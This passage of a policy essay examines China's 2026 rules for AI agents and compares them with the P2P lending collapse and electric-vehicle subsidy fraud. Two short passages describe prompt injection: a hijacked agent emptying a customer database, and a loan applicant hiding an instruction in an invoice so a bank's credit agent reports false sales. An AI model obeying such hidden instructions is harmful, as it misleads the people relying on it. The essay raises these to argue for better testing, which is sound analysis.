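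The standards are ahead of the market. Ao Li, a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Science and Technology Daily in November that connections between agents from different companies were still in technical trials. The codes also don't prevent prompt injection. An agent hijacked by a hidden instruction still presents a valid code while it empties a customer database. The code helps investigators afterwards if someone kept a record of what the agent did.

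On 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, 20 organisations, including Ao's academy, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant and Douyin, launched a pact on the development of agents. Its eight measures include commitments to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run and cut them off when they behave abnormally. The signatories also promise to share information about threats and to work to keep models, plugins and skills reliable.

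This last promise could be more useful than the March advice to read a skill's code before installing it, because a company that runs a skill market can check every skill in it. But the pact is a voluntary industry initiative. It also commits the signatories to offering easier tools for building agents and promoting wider use of agents, and they are most likely to carry out that part because they have a commercial interest in it.

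Two days later, MIIT went further with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent already installed. Notices rank low among Chinese legal documents, but MIIT tied this one to its existing power to license phones. A phone needs the ministry's network-access licence before anyone can sell it in China, so a manufacturer that ignores the notice may be unable to sell its phones there.

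During testing for the licence, the manufacturer must show that the agent works properly with the device. It must also pass an assessment of how criminals could use the device for fraud, and a test of its defences against fraud. The requirement for the agent's identity code is softer. In the wording published by National Business Daily (2026), the manufacturer "must" test the agent with the device, while the agent "should refer to" the national standards for its identity code.

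The obligations continue after the phone goes on sale. According to Shanghai Securities News (2026), companies used to release new functions first and report them later. Now, before each online upgrade of the agent, they must send MIIT a plan covering the upgrade's timing, scale and safeguards, and experts assess the upgrade before users receive it. This is sensible for software whose behaviour can change overnight, although an expert review could delay an urgent security fix. Press accounts do not mention an exception for emergencies.

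App developers must also declare, by electronic signature, whether they allow agents to operate their apps. This protects users from an agent that operates a banking app without permission, but it also lets the owner of a popular app shut out a competitor's agent. Doubao's assistant operates other companies' apps directly, so ByteDance could lose more from refusals than a phone maker whose agent mainly uses the phone's own system functions.

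MIIT had approved at least five agent phones before it published the notice. It approved the first, a Nubia phone with the Doubao assistant, in late August, and three Honor models and a phone from a StepFun subsidiary on 29 September, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026). Phone shipments in China had fallen 4.2% in the first half of the year, so manufacturers needed a new reason for people to upgrade. A ministry official told Xinhua that the notice would help release consumer demand as well as protect users, so the ministry is again promoting and restraining a product in the same document.

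These rules do not cover OpenClaw, the program that started the debate. They apply to products such as phones that come with an agent preinstalled, and firms download OpenClaw to their office computers themselves. Longgang's "lobster box" comes closer to being covered, but it is a storage device, and MIIT did not name storage devices among the products.

### An office agent and a bank's credit agent

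Suppose a small distributor of machine parts in Longgang runs an agent that reads customers' emails, drafts quotations and updates the stock list. The distributor applies to a bank for a loan of 300,000 yuan, and the bank uses its own agent to examine the application. The table shows the checks each agent would face under the Opinions, assuming regulators treat lending as sensitive.

| Stage | Distributor's office agent | Bank's credit agent |
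|---|---|---|
| Permission | The owner decides | Cyberspace authorities and the financial regulator decide whether to allow the use |
| Before launch | The company's own compliance assessment; a third-party test if it wants one | Filing and testing, once regulators have written the requirements |
| In operation | Platform rules; the owner approves certain actions | Sector rules; bank staff approve certain actions |
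| After a fault | The platform may act; the firm answers for leaked personal data | Regulators may order a recall; the bank answers for leaked personal data |

The distributor's agent gets very little outside scrutiny. If the firm rents the agent from a cloud platform, the platform's rules apply. If it installed the program itself, the only checks are the owner's good sense and the Personal Information Protection Law, which provides for penalties after a leak but not for inspection of settings beforehand. The agent is also exempt from the measures on humanlike AI because it is a work assistant.

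The bank's agent could independently collect the distributor's tax records and flag an unusual drop in sales. It might need an employee's approval to ask the distributor for more documents, and a loan officer would make the final decision. This division follows item 6, but the bank could justify a different one because the agencies specified no examples.

However, item 6 protects the user, which here is the bank. It gives the distributor, whose loan is at stake, no right to know what the agent did or to overrule it. The existing Personal Information Protection Law partly fills this gap for individuals, who can demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their interests and can refuse a decision that a machine made alone. A sole trader who applies in their own name can use these rights, but a company probably cannot, because it has no personal information of its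 own.

The stricter tier would also have to cover hostile applicants. A distributor could hide an instruction in an uploaded invoice that tells the agent to report healthy sales. A useful test before launch would include such documents, because honest applications alone would not show how the agent handles the attack the bank is most likely to face. The Opinions encourage work on testing methods but leave what the tests contain to later standards.

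At least for the bank, the system in the table is still more an intention than a working system. Item 11 gives regulators a basis for writing requirements, and the bank's existing legal duties apply in the meantime. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Beijing, told Shanghai Securities News that independent security audits should become a mandatory national standard for agents on devices, which implies they are not mandatory yet.

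### What changes for a district

The stricter tier affects a district's subsidy decisions the most. If regulators have to approve an agent before a hospital or bank can use it, the district gains nothing by subsidising an agent they reject. The district can still help a local firm pay for the tests, which would be a better use of the money than paying for installation.

Office agents made up much of what the March packages supported, and the Opinions barely change the district's calculation for them. The Opinions do not raise the district's share of the loss. Self-assessment might reduce the loss a little, which would make the subsidy slightly more attractive to the district. If it cut the expected loss in the earlier invented example from 200,000 yuan to 150,000, the district's expected gain would rise from 40,000 yuan to 45,000, while the country would still lose 50,000 yuan on the deployment.

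Item 12 could do more, although it places no obligation on districts. The agencies want third parties to test agents and recognise one another's results. This could provide the kind of accepted test that was hard to find in March. If a certificate counted everywhere, a district could refuse to pay for untested agents with little risk of losing founders, because a founder who moved to a neighbouring district would often want the same certificate anyway.

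Other provisions push districts towards spending more. The agencies call in item 37 for pilot programmes in industrial clusters and for leading demonstration projects, and districts will compete to host them. A district that already has many agents in use has a stronger case for being chosen. Districts can also show a visiting official a busy factory more easily than they can show that they prevented a leak.

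The three agencies also plan a set of indicators to evaluate the development of agents, and the choice of indicators could affect districts more than any of the security items. If the agencies mainly count agents in use and compare regions, local officials will have a new reason to subsidise agents without asking how they are configured. If the agencies also count serious leaks and recalls, and attribute them to the district that paid for the agent, bad deployments would count against local officials.

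## Peer-to-peer lending, 2013 to 2020

A decade before the OpenClaw subsidies, Chinese provinces promoted peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms, another new technology that central regulators did not yet control. These websites connect savers with individuals and small firms that want loans. New lending on Chinese platforms reached about 2.8 trillion yuan in 2017. By mid-November 2020 no platforms were left, and investors were still waiting for most of the more than 800 billion yuan the platforms owed them.

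### How matching turned into banking

Peer-to-peer lending came from Britain, where the first platform opened in 2005. A platform advertises loans, checks borrowers and charges a fee, while lenders put up the money and bear the loss if a borrower defaults. China's first platform opened in 2007, when the country's banks served small borrowers and savers badly. Fewer than half of small and medium-sized firms could get what they needed from banks, according to *Government Affiliation and Peer-To-Peer Lending Platforms in China* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2021). Bank deposits paid about 3% a year, while platforms offered more than 10%.

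Lenders had little information about borrowers. In 2014 only a third of Chinese adults had a credit score, compared with 89% of Americans (Chen, Hu and Zhang, *Monitoring Fintech Firms*, 2023). Platforms competed for nervous savers by guaranteeing their principal, and the practice soon spread through the industry. The guarantee moved the risk of default from lenders to platforms, which rarely had enough money to cover the losses. A platform with 5 million yuan of its own that guaranteed 500 million yuan of loans would lose all its money if 1% of the loans defaulted.

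Many platforms then went beyond matching lenders with borrowers. *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with executives, lawyers and officials in 2017 and 2018. A Shenzhen executive explained how one well-known platform worked, using the example of 100 million yuan lent to 10,000 people. The company charged borrowers 30%, packaged the loans into investment products and sold them to savers with a 10% return, keeping the difference to cover defaults and make a profit. It was in effect a bank, but without a bank's capital or protection for depositors. The executive thought a platform that only matched people was doomed, because the underwriters would take most of the profit and leave it with the risk.

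A platform that pools money can also promise savers repayment in three months while it lends for a year. It then needs new savers' money to repay the old ones, even if every loan is real. Regulators later found it very hard to tell such platforms from Ponzi schemes, in which the loans are invented and early investors are repaid with later investors' deposits.

### Praise, rent and borrowed names

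In 2013 the central government adopted the national goal of financial inclusion, meaning better access to finance for people whom banks neglect. Premier Li Keqiang and central bank governor Zhou Xiaochuan publicly supported the new peer-to-peer lending industry, according to TechNode (2019). Some state-owned enterprises founded their own platforms.

The provinces followed quickly. Guo (2016), in *金融央地关系视角下的 P2P 网络借贷监管*, a Peking University working paper on how the centre and the provinces divided P2P supervision, counts the provincial governments whose annual work reports mentioned internet finance. There were three in 2014 (Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangsu) and 15 in 2015. All of the 15 except Guangdong and Chongqing promised to promote it. Several provinces also issued separate documents to encourage the industry.

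Two provinces offered terms that resemble parts of the 2026 agent packages. In December 2015 Shaanxi announced an internet-finance fund to pay for rent subsidies, recruitment and awards. In January 2016 Jiangxi offered 500,000 yuan to any internet-finance company in the province that listed on the "New Third Board", a national market for small companies' shares, and promised to let companies put "internet finance" in their names. Police in Beijing had begun investigating Ezubao, the industry's largest fraud, on 8 December, so both provinces were still recruiting companies as the first major scandal broke, although Beijing and Shanghai had begun to refuse new registrations by then or soon afterwards.

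Almost 80% of Shanghai's platforms had a financial term in their company name or business description, while Tianjin allowed none of its 40 platforms to use one. Savers could easily take such a term as a sign that a financial regulator had checked the company, though it had usually gone through the same registration as a shop. Guo also warns that industry associations set up with government help could give credibility to the platforms they were supposed to discipline.

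Jiang and colleagues traced the shareholders of 4,210 platforms and found that state-owned enterprises held shares in 130 of them. By February 2018, 12.3% of these had closed, compared with 66.1% of the others. After allowing for size and province, a platform with a state shareholder was 87.2% less likely to fail at any given time. It also attracted more than twice as many investors, who accepted interest rates about two percentage points lower. State enterprises may have chosen better platforms, so these figures do not prove that state ownership made a platform safer.

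The same study examines platforms that falsely claimed to have a state shareholder. They otherwise resembled ordinary private platforms, but the false claim drew significantly more investors to them until someone exposed it, and then their business shrank. Ezubao profited from the same trust in the state, since its advertising gave people the impression that the government had endorsed it.

### Rules from the centre, supervisors from the provinces

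On 18 July 2015 the central bank and nine other agencies issued guiding opinions on internet finance under the slogan of encouraging innovation and guarding against risk. According to the law firm Han Kun, the opinions offered the industry tax support and encouraged its companies to list on Chinese stock markets. They also limited platforms to acting as intermediaries, so that platforms could not raise their own funds to lend (Cai 2015, *Central bank clips wings of P2P firms*), and put the banking regulator in charge of the platforms. Like the opinions on AI agents, the text set no penalties of its own. In October 2015 China Policy predicted that financial stability and the interests of state banks would ultimately decide the matter.

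In August 2016, the China Banking Regulatory Commission issued the binding *Interim Measures* (2016) for P2P platforms jointly with MIIT, CAC and the police ministry. The measures banned platforms from taking deposits and from guaranteeing principal or interest. A person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan on one platform and 1 million across all platforms, while a company could borrow at most 1 million on one platform and 5 million across all platforms. Every platform, including those already operating, had to register with its local financial regulator.

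Under the measures, the banking regulator wrote the rules and regulated business conduct, while provincial governments handled registration and most daily supervision. The agencies set no minimum capital, so local offices had no simple ground for rejecting weak applicants. Guo, writing in the month the measures appeared, thought the lack of a minimum was a mistake. In a sample of 4,411 platforms, 1,101 had already run into trouble. The share in trouble was 26.7% among platforms whose largest shareholder was an individual and 11.8% among those whose largest shareholder was a company. An earlier study had found more failures among platforms with under 30 million yuan in registered capital. A basic entry test would probably have kept out some of the worst platforms.

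Guo worried more about geography, because five provinces and cities held 63.3% of the platforms but any platform could raise money nationwide. At one Shanghai platform, Niwodai, only 34.5% of the lenders and 4.9% of the borrowers lived in Shanghai. If its lenders had invested similar amounts, Shanghai savers would have borne about a third of the losses from a collapse (this share is k in the earlier model), while the city kept the offices and jobs. Guo predicted that provinces would pass supervision down to cities, as they had done with small-loan companies. At each lower level, a larger share of the potential victims would live outside the supervising government's area.

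City finance bureaus handed supervision of the platforms to their districts, some of which had no staff for it, according to a 2019 Reuters investigation carried by Asian Legal Business. The banking regulator's Shanghai branch had about 300 people, while the city's finance bureau had between 16 and 39 at the end of 2016. Platforms submitted accounts every month, but a former regulator said there was no time to analyse them. In Hebei, the province around Beijing, the largest platform said the finance bureau had ignored 200 of its reports and requests. In the summer of 2019, Hebei's authorities asked every platform to close.

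### The registration that never came

Han Kun told clients in August 2016 that they had twelve months to comply. A year later, platforms were still waiting to register. In April 2018 the Chinese press reported that another deadline was close. That deadline also passed without a working system.

Chen, Deakin and colleagues found that the requirements were so confusing and changeable that platforms could not register in practice. A lawyer in Shenzhen said that a platform apparently needed approval from seven departments. It also had to keep customers' money in a bank with a branch in the city, which ruled out the small banks that had charged 100,000 to 200,000 yuan a year for the service. Large banks were reluctant to take the business and charged ten times as much.

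In April 2019 a new pilot scheme, which the government never officially published, leaked to the press. It would have required platforms to hold 500 million yuan in paid-up capital to operate nationally and 50 million to operate regionally. The average private platform in Jiang and colleagues' data had registered capital of about 41 million, so most of the industry would not have met even the regional requirement.

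Lending nearly tripled between the first central rules and the peak, as the table shows. The figures come from Guo; Chen, Hu and Zhang; and Chen, Deakin and colleagues.

| Year | Central step | New lending, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No specific rules | 253 |
| 2015 | Guiding opinions (July) | 982 |
| 2016 | Interim Measures (August) | 2,063 |
| 2017 | First deadline for compliance passes (August) | 2,805 |
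| 2018 | Checklist of 108 questions for inspectors (August) | Just under 1,800 |
| 2019 | Leaked pilot scheme; order to convert or leave | 965 |

The rules drove out many small platforms, but the survivors took in far more money. A saver in 2017 could reasonably have assumed that a platform still operating after two years of tighter rules had passed some kind of inspection.

A local government that doubted a platform had little reason to act early. Closing it would have forced officials to explain the missing money immediately to a crowd of investors, while a platform left open might recover, or fail after they had moved to another post. Officials also rarely had proof to justify acting sooner, because a platform that guarantees returns looks healthy until new deposits stop.

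### Ezubao, the summer of 2018 and closure

Ezubao had taken in more than 50 billion yuan from 909,500 investors, according to *Monetary Policies versus Regulatory Policies*, a study of P2P interest rates. Guo puts the total at 74.5 billion, which may include money that Ezubao had already returned to early investors. Ezubao's chairman admitted at trial that the company had invented projects to raise funds. Victims lived in all 31 provinces, and thousands of them protested in the streets.

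A broader wave followed between June and August 2018, when 243 platforms failed and investors protested again. The banking regulator ordered help from the four state companies that had once taken over the big banks' bad loans, though reports differ on whether they had to buy P2P debts or only give advice and services. Hunan, Shandong, Henan and Chongqing later banned P2P lending outright. Many of the failed platforms were large. When Tuandai.com collapsed in March 2019, it had 220,000 investors and 14.5 billion yuan in outstanding loans, an average of about 66,000 yuan per investor.

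The central government gave up on registration because of these failures. In January 2019 the office running the campaign issued a document, known as No. 175, telling platforms with exposed risks to shut down even if the police were not investigating them, according to SinoInsider's *Risk Watch* (2019). In November regulators planned to let compliant platforms become small-loan companies within two years, according to FinTech Futures' *China culls almost 6,000 P2P lenders in industry crackdown*. But by April 2020 the only former platforms with the necessary licence were those that already had one, either themselves or through a related company.

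Outstanding peer-to-peer loans fell from 1.3 trillion yuan in June 2018 to 540.8 billion in November 2019, according to *China's Scandal-Ridden P2P Sector Continues Shrinking* (Han 2019). China Banking News reported 29 platforms at the end of June 2020, 15 at the end of August and three at the start of November. By mid-November there were none, according to *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (Xinhua 2020). Officials put the peak number of platforms at about 5,000. Other counts range from fewer than 2,600 to about 6,000, partly because some include every platform that ever opened.

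At its height the peer-to-peer lending industry had 50 million investors, according to Caixin (2020). In August 2020 the head of the banking regulator said that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan. By February 2021 police had recovered assets worth more than 80 billion yuan, about a tenth of that sum (Caixin, *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms*, 2021).

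The shutdown also closed platforms that had not failed. Of the 130 platforms with a state shareholder in Jiang and colleagues' data, 114 were still operating in February 2018, and none survived as a P2P lender. Chen, Deakin and colleagues think the regulator had little choice by then, because separating sound platforms from Ponzi schemes would have taken too long and been too risky politically. Doing so at the start would have been easier, but no authority was responsible for deciding which platforms could enter the market. Shanghai could stop registering platforms, but its residents could still lose their savings to a platform in Jiangxi.

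### Was local promotion to blame?

In *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China*, the legal scholars Huang and Wang (2021) attribute the industry's collapse more to how the state divided its powers than to the business itself. They argue that the central government reacted late and then too harshly, while local regulators could not balance growth against investor protection. The central government had also given local regulators supervisory duties without full power to carry them out, so it was unclear who was responsible for failures. Huang and Wang recommend a clear division of powers, more independent local regulators and a formal way for the two levels to coordinate.

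The statistical evidence that friendly local governments led to more fraud is weak. *Business Friendliness* (2021) studied 2,941 "runaway" platforms that had failed or absconded by 2016, with losses of about 116 billion yuan for 4.6 million lenders. Provinces that were more attractive to business had more runaways, but the result was only marginally significant, and it lost significance once the researchers accounted for spending on police, prosecutors and courts. Provinces that spent a larger share of their budgets on these had fewer runaways. The study measured friendliness with a Forbes ranking of cities based on things like size, costs and freight capacity, which is a poor measure of subsidies or endorsements.

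Guo's figures do not fit the idea neatly either. Shandong, Hebei and Beijing were equally strict about letting platforms use financial names, yet about a third of platforms in Shandong and Hebei ran into trouble, compared with about 15% in Beijing.

Politics affected when the losses came to light. He and Li (2020) found in *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms* that the owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off with the money shortly before major political events, and more likely to do so or declare bankruptcy afterwards. The pattern was stronger for platforms with political connections and in provinces whose officials had close ties to the central government. He and Li take this as a sign that political incentives affected when officials intervened. If so, some investors probably put money into platforms that officials already knew were in trouble.

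The main rival explanation is that the industry would have collapsed even without local support, because it attracted fraudsters and lacked the data to judge borrowers. Jiang and colleagues attribute 40% of closures to fraud and 18% to poor performance, with no known cause for the rest. Yangguang Huang, in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?*, argues that fierce competition, the lure of fraud and limited regulatory capacity pushed platforms into guaranteeing investors' principal, and that naive investors made these guarantees more attractive to offer. On this view, better disclosure might not have helped, since many savers looked only at the guarantee. Some borrowers also repaid one platform with a loan from another, which could not see the first debt because platforms did not share credit records.

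This explains more of the growth than local promotion does. Only three provincial-level governments mentioned internet finance in their 2014 work reports, when lending was already growing fast, and the known subsidies were small compared with what a platform could earn from savers. But fraud and poor data do not explain why the losses grew so large, because supervisors could have stopped many frauds while they were small. Comparisons with other countries cannot settle how much supervision mattered. Britain, for example, from 2014 required platforms to get authorisation from its national financial regulator, but it also had far better credit records.

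Chen, Hu and Zhang offer better evidence from inside China. They followed platforms from 2007 to 2019 and measured the drive from each one to its local regulator's office. A 10% longer drive was associated with about a 10% higher chance of collapse. Fraudsters might choose remote offices on purpose, so the researchers also looked at Hangzhou, where the city government moved its offices, including the financial regulator, in October 2016. Platforms that ended up farther away became more likely to collapse than platforms in other cities. New subway stations near a platform made it less likely to collapse. In both cases the platforms faced the same borrowers and the same poor credit records as before.

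Other changes in Hangzhou that autumn could explain part of the result, but the researchers also found that distance mattered less in cities that spent more on financial supervision. Greater distance raised the risk of fraudulent collapse and reduced the chance of an orderly exit. Local supervision therefore seems to have worked where officials visited, but most cities had far too few officials for the number of platforms they had let in.

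## Electric vehicle subsidies, 2009 to 2026

Unlike peer-to-peer lending, electric vehicles had a national entry test. From 2009 the central government paid part of the price of each electric car or bus, but only if the model met its technical requirements and appeared in its catalogue. Provinces and cities added their own money and did much of the checking. China now makes more electric vehicles than any other country, but some manufacturers collected subsidies for buses they never built.

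### How a vehicle earned its subsidy

The buyer was the official recipient of the central subsidy, but the government paid it to the manufacturer. Under Chongqing's 2016 subsidy rules, the manufacturer deducted the subsidy from the price and later claimed that amount from the government. The amount depended mainly on the vehicle's performance. The Chinese government's *2016年新能源汽车推广应用补助标准* (2015) set the subsidy at 25,000 yuan for a battery car with a range of 100 km and 55,000 yuan for one with a range of 250 km. The subsidy for a bus 10 to 12 metres long could be up to 500,000 yuan.

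Cities could match these sums. The Shenzhen government's *2016年新能源汽车推广应用深圳市财政补助标准* adds subsidies of up to 60,000 yuan per car and 500,000 yuan per bus, so a single bus could in theory receive a million yuan.

The catalogue recorded the features of each model that determined the payment. One 2020 batch lists a small truck's dimensions, weight, range (155 km), battery type and battery energy density (the energy stored per kilogram). Inspectors could compare a real truck with this entry.

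The 2017 subsidy rules also required batteries to meet national standards for safety and service life. Such standards are only recommendations under Chinese law, but manufacturers that did not meet them lost the subsidy. Few customers would have paid full price, so the standards became close to compulsory.

The thresholds for cars rose as the payments fell. The table draws on *Adjustment to Subsidies for New Energy Vehicles in China* (2017), a policy note from the International Council on Clean Transportation, and on notices from the Beijing Municipal Government.

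| Year | Minimum range, battery car | Minimum energy density, car battery | Central cap for a 10–12 m battery bus, before adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100 km | None | 500,000 yuan |
| 2017 | 100 km | 90 Wh/kg | 300,000 yuan |
| 2018 | 150 km | 105 Wh/kg | 180,000 yuan |
| 2019 | 250 km | 125 Wh/kg | 90,000 yuan |

A car with a range of 120 km qualified for a subsidy of 25,000 yuan in 2016, 20,000 in 2017 and nothing in 2018. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2020年新能源汽车推广补贴方案及产品技术要求* shows the minimum range rising again to 300 km, with a price ceiling of 300,000 yuan that excluded most luxury cars. Batteries were improving worldwide, so some of the increase in range would have happened anyway, but Chinese companies that did not improve their cars soon lost the subsidy.

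Subsidies that rewarded energy density made safety harder to ensure. Batteries that contain nickel and cobalt store more energy per kilogram than those made with lithium iron phosphate, but they catch fire more easily. In January 2016 the industry ministry stopped admitting buses with nickel-based batteries to the catalogue while it assessed the danger. Few operators would buy a bus without the subsidy, so the ministry did not need to ban these buses. A security alert about OpenClaw had no comparable financial effect.

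Yet within a year the government was paying a 10% bonus for cars with denser batteries and up to 20% for buses. The same 2017 rules temporarily waived a test that nickel-based batteries have more trouble passing, in which a nail pierces the battery to cause a short circuit. The safer lithium iron phosphate batteries eventually caught up in density. The 2020 catalogue includes a dump truck with one that stores 160 Wh/kg, well above the density that cars had needed a year earlier.

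### Phantom buses

Subsidies rose sharply at set thresholds, so manufacturers could gain by designing vehicles to just exceed them. In 2016 the central government subsidy was at most 100,000 yuan for a bus exactly six metres long, but could reach 250,000 yuan for one a few centimetres longer. Shenzhen's subsidy used the same steps, so the combined subsidy for the longer bus could reach 500,000 yuan there. At these rates, the subsidies for a small, cheaply built bus could plausibly exceed the cost of making it.

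According to Radio Free Asia's *China Fights Fraud in The Auto Sector*, the newspaper Economic Observer reported that instead of building new electric vehicles, manufacturers were putting batteries into existing models and selling them to phantom companies. The finance minister raised the problem publicly in January 2016, and the finance ministry then investigated 90 manufacturers and 401,000 vehicles.

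In September it named five bus makers that had claimed 1.01 billion yuan for 3,547 unfinished or unsold vehicles, an average of about 285,000 yuan each (Li, 2016, *NEV subsidies making a U-turn*). Gemsea, a bus maker in the eastern city of Suzhou, had forged documents for 1,131 vehicles and collected 261.6 million yuan. It had made no electric buses, according to the Associated Press report *China's electric vehicle industry shaken by scandal* (2016). The largest sum, 520 million yuan, went to a Suzhou company in the King Long group. Together, the two Suzhou companies accounted for more than three quarters of the money.

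Gemsea lost its production licence and had to return the money. The other four had to repay what they had wrongly received and pay a fine of 50% of that amount, according to IndustryWeek's *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe* (2016). They also lost their subsidies for 2016. The fine alone was a weak deterrent. A company that falsely claims 100 million yuan gains 100 million if it isn't caught and loses 50 million if it is, so cheating is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds two thirds. For a company that planned to stay in business, losing future subsidies was probably the greater threat.

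Other companies built real vehicles but described them falsely. In October 2016 the finance ministry punished two Chongqing manufacturers, Lifan and Hengtong, after finding that their vehicles had smaller batteries than declared. Fortune China (2016) reported that 2,395 Lifan cars and 1,176 Hengtong vehicles did not qualify for subsidies. A car's range determined the payment, and a smaller battery shortens that range but is not visible from outside.

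The full extent of the fraud is uncertain, but Caixin Global's *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (2017) gives an estimate of 10 billion yuan. The central government paid out 33.4 billion yuan in subsidies between 2009 and 2015, so the fraud was large even if the estimate also includes local money.

### How local officials confirmed the sales

Officials usually checked a manufacturer's sales by counting the licences that local registration offices had issued for its vehicles. According to the ICCT, some manufacturers bribed those offices to issue licences for vehicles that did not exist. Sales of private cars were harder to fake because ordinary buyers register their cars in person, whereas a bus maker could sell a whole fleet to a friendly company and deal with one office.

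Bribery was probably only part of the problem, because local officials also had reasons to want high sales. The Hunan Department of Finance's *湖南省2016-2020年新能源汽车推广应用奖补政策* (2016) makes city governments responsible for meeting adoption targets. China's Ministry of Transport required at least nine provinces and cities, including Jiangsu, to raise the new-energy share of new and replacement buses from 40% in 2015 to 80% in 2019. A city that exposed a false sale moved further from its target and lost central money for a local factory.

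In the earlier model, the district pays the subsidy, s, which gives it some reason for caution. The central government paid most of the electric vehicle subsidy, so a city that did not match it could gain jobs and taxes from a false claim at almost no cost, as long as nobody in Beijing checked.

A case in Nanjing shows how hard it can be to establish who ordered a sale. A city bus company signed contracts for electric taxis from BYD, now the country's largest electric carmaker, but apparently never took delivery. Each taxi cost 300,000 yuan and qualified for 117,000 yuan in subsidies. ChinaFile's *Chinese Electric Vehicle Manufacturer BYD's Image Hurt by Scandal Involving Dealer's Suicide* reports that a bus company executive said the order came from the city's transport bureau, while a bureau official blamed people higher up.

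The central government responded with new rules from 2017. A vehicle not owned by a private buyer had to travel 30,000 km before its maker could receive the subsidy, and every new electric vehicle had to carry equipment that reported its movements. The following autumn, empty electric buses began circling Linfen, a city in the northern province of Shanxi.

A local tourism company had bought 411 electric buses and was using 60, according to Caixin Global's *Empty Buses Allegedly Help Automaker Get Its Hands On Electric Car Subsidies* (2017). About half came from a Nanjing manufacturer, Golden Dragon, which had discounted the price in expectation of the subsidy. People close to Golden Dragon said the tourism company had agreed to repay the discount if the buses did not reach 30,000 km within two years. If those buses never carried passengers, they would have to drive about 6 million km empty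 in total to meet that condition. The tourism company's manager said the trips kept the batteries in good condition, but technicians told Caixin Global that driving the buses every week would damage them.

Linfen's traffic police had noticed the buses by late October, but the vehicles and drivers had valid licences, so transport officials found no reason to seize the buses. The city told the company that it would cancel the mileage, but this may have had no effect because Nanjing's government was responsible for checking Golden Dragon's claims. Monitoring equipment could show that a bus had moved, but not whether anyone was on board.

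A similar trick appeared before the national subsidy expired. According to Insurance Business' *Chinese EV manufacturers accused of using insurance to boost sales figures*, the carmaker Neta had unsold cars insured so that it could record them as sales, a practice that reportedly began in late 2022. Each new check was sensible, but it gave companies a new figure to inflate. Officials who pay for AI agents based on invoices or tokens face the same problem.

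Still, the checks seem to have made fraud less profitable. An industry ministry audit of claims for 2016 to 2020 found 21,725 ineligible vehicles and 864.9 million yuan in improper subsidies, according to The Standard's *China's Chery, BYD may have to repay subsidies after audit finds irregularities*. This is far below the 10 billion estimated for the earlier period, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of claim, and the later one includes vehicles that had not been driven far enough.

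### Cities that favoured their own carmakers

Cities also used subsidies to protect local companies. In 2014 the State Council told them to follow the national catalogue and forbade them to create their own catalogues or to require manufacturers to build a local factory. Many cities found ways around this. Beijing, for example, did not subsidise plug-in hybrids. This favoured its own carmaker, BAIC, which had given up developing them, over BYD, which sold many.

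*How Local China Built the EV Boom* (Lu and Ma, 2026) reports that BYD promised factories to at least nine cities in return for favourable access to land, labour and logistics, but does not say that the cities required the factories. CarSalesBase, a blog and a weak source, reports that some cities demanded local assembly, leading BYD to build small plants in seven cities.

It is less clear whether Shanghai favoured local carmakers. The city's subsidy rules cite the State Council's 2014 guidance, but pay according to Shanghai's own register of approved models and exclude imports. The 2017 register nevertheless includes several BYD models. The Shanghai government's *新能源汽车推广应用专项资金2017年分配结果* shows that two BYD companies received 467 million yuan that year. In 2018 they received 117 million, while Shanghai's own SAIC received 262 million, or 45% of the total, according to the Shanghai Commission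 of Economy and Informatization's *新能源汽车推广应用专项资金2018年分配结果*. Payments can lag behind sales, so two years of figures are not enough to tell whether the city favoured SAIC or its residents bought more SAIC cars.

The central government gradually phased out the local subsidies that made local favouritism possible. It limited them to half the central amount from 2017 and told cities to stop subsidising most purchases in 2019. Hunan, for example, stopped subsidising vehicles registered after 25 June 2019, except for buses and fuel-cell vehicles, according to the Hunan Department of Industry and Information Technology's *关于开展湖南省2020年及以前年度新能源汽车推广应用省级奖补资金清算工作的通知* (2021).

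But the central government also protected Chinese companies. Until June 2019, it subsidised only vehicles with batteries from a list of approved manufacturers that excluded foreign companies, according to *Why China Succeeds* (2026). A rule presented as a quality standard can easily serve as a trade barrier, and outsiders may struggle to tell which purpose matters more.

Shanghai kept its register after the subsidies ended. The city's 2026 procedure requires manufacturers to register their models before customers can use a special quota of licence plates. Plates for petrol cars once cost up to 100,000 yuan, so access to the quota could be worth more than the old national subsidy.

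### What the money achieved

*The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), by the American think tank CSIS, estimates that government support for China's electric vehicle industry totaled US$230.9 billion between 2009 and 2023. Most of this was purchase subsidies and exemptions from a 10% sales tax. China's tax authority reported much smaller exemptions for 2022 and 2023 than CSIS had estimated, and using the official figures would reduce the total to about US$191 billion. However, the estimate excludes cheap land and loans, local governments' investments in carmakers, and support for battery companies. One battery company, CATL, received US$809 million in government support in 2023.

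The policy largely met its own aims. The government wanted 5 million electric vehicles on the road by 2020 and had about 4.9 million by the end of that year. Li (2025) reports in *China's Electric Vehicle Boom* that they made up 44.3% of new car sales in the first half of 2025. Lu and Ma write that China became the largest exporter of passenger vehicles in 2023. According to CSIS, support fell from about US$13,860 per vehicle in 2018 to just under US$4,800 in 2023. This is consistent with the industry needing less help.

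The best evidence that subsidies raised sales comes from the central government's order to cancel local subsidies. *Effectiveness of electric vehicle subsidies in China* (Zhang, Burke and Wang, 2024) studied 316 cities from 2016 to 2019 and found that subsidies had increased sales considerably. Cities might offer larger subsidies where demand is already strong, so a simple comparison could mislead. The paper instead used the timing of the order, which individual cities did not control.

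That does not prove that subsidies created a competitive industry. Mazzocco (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, gave much of the credit to timing, because the support arrived when batteries were improving, customers were becoming more interested, and many established foreign carmakers were dismissing the technology. The same spending ten years earlier might have produced little besides poor cars.

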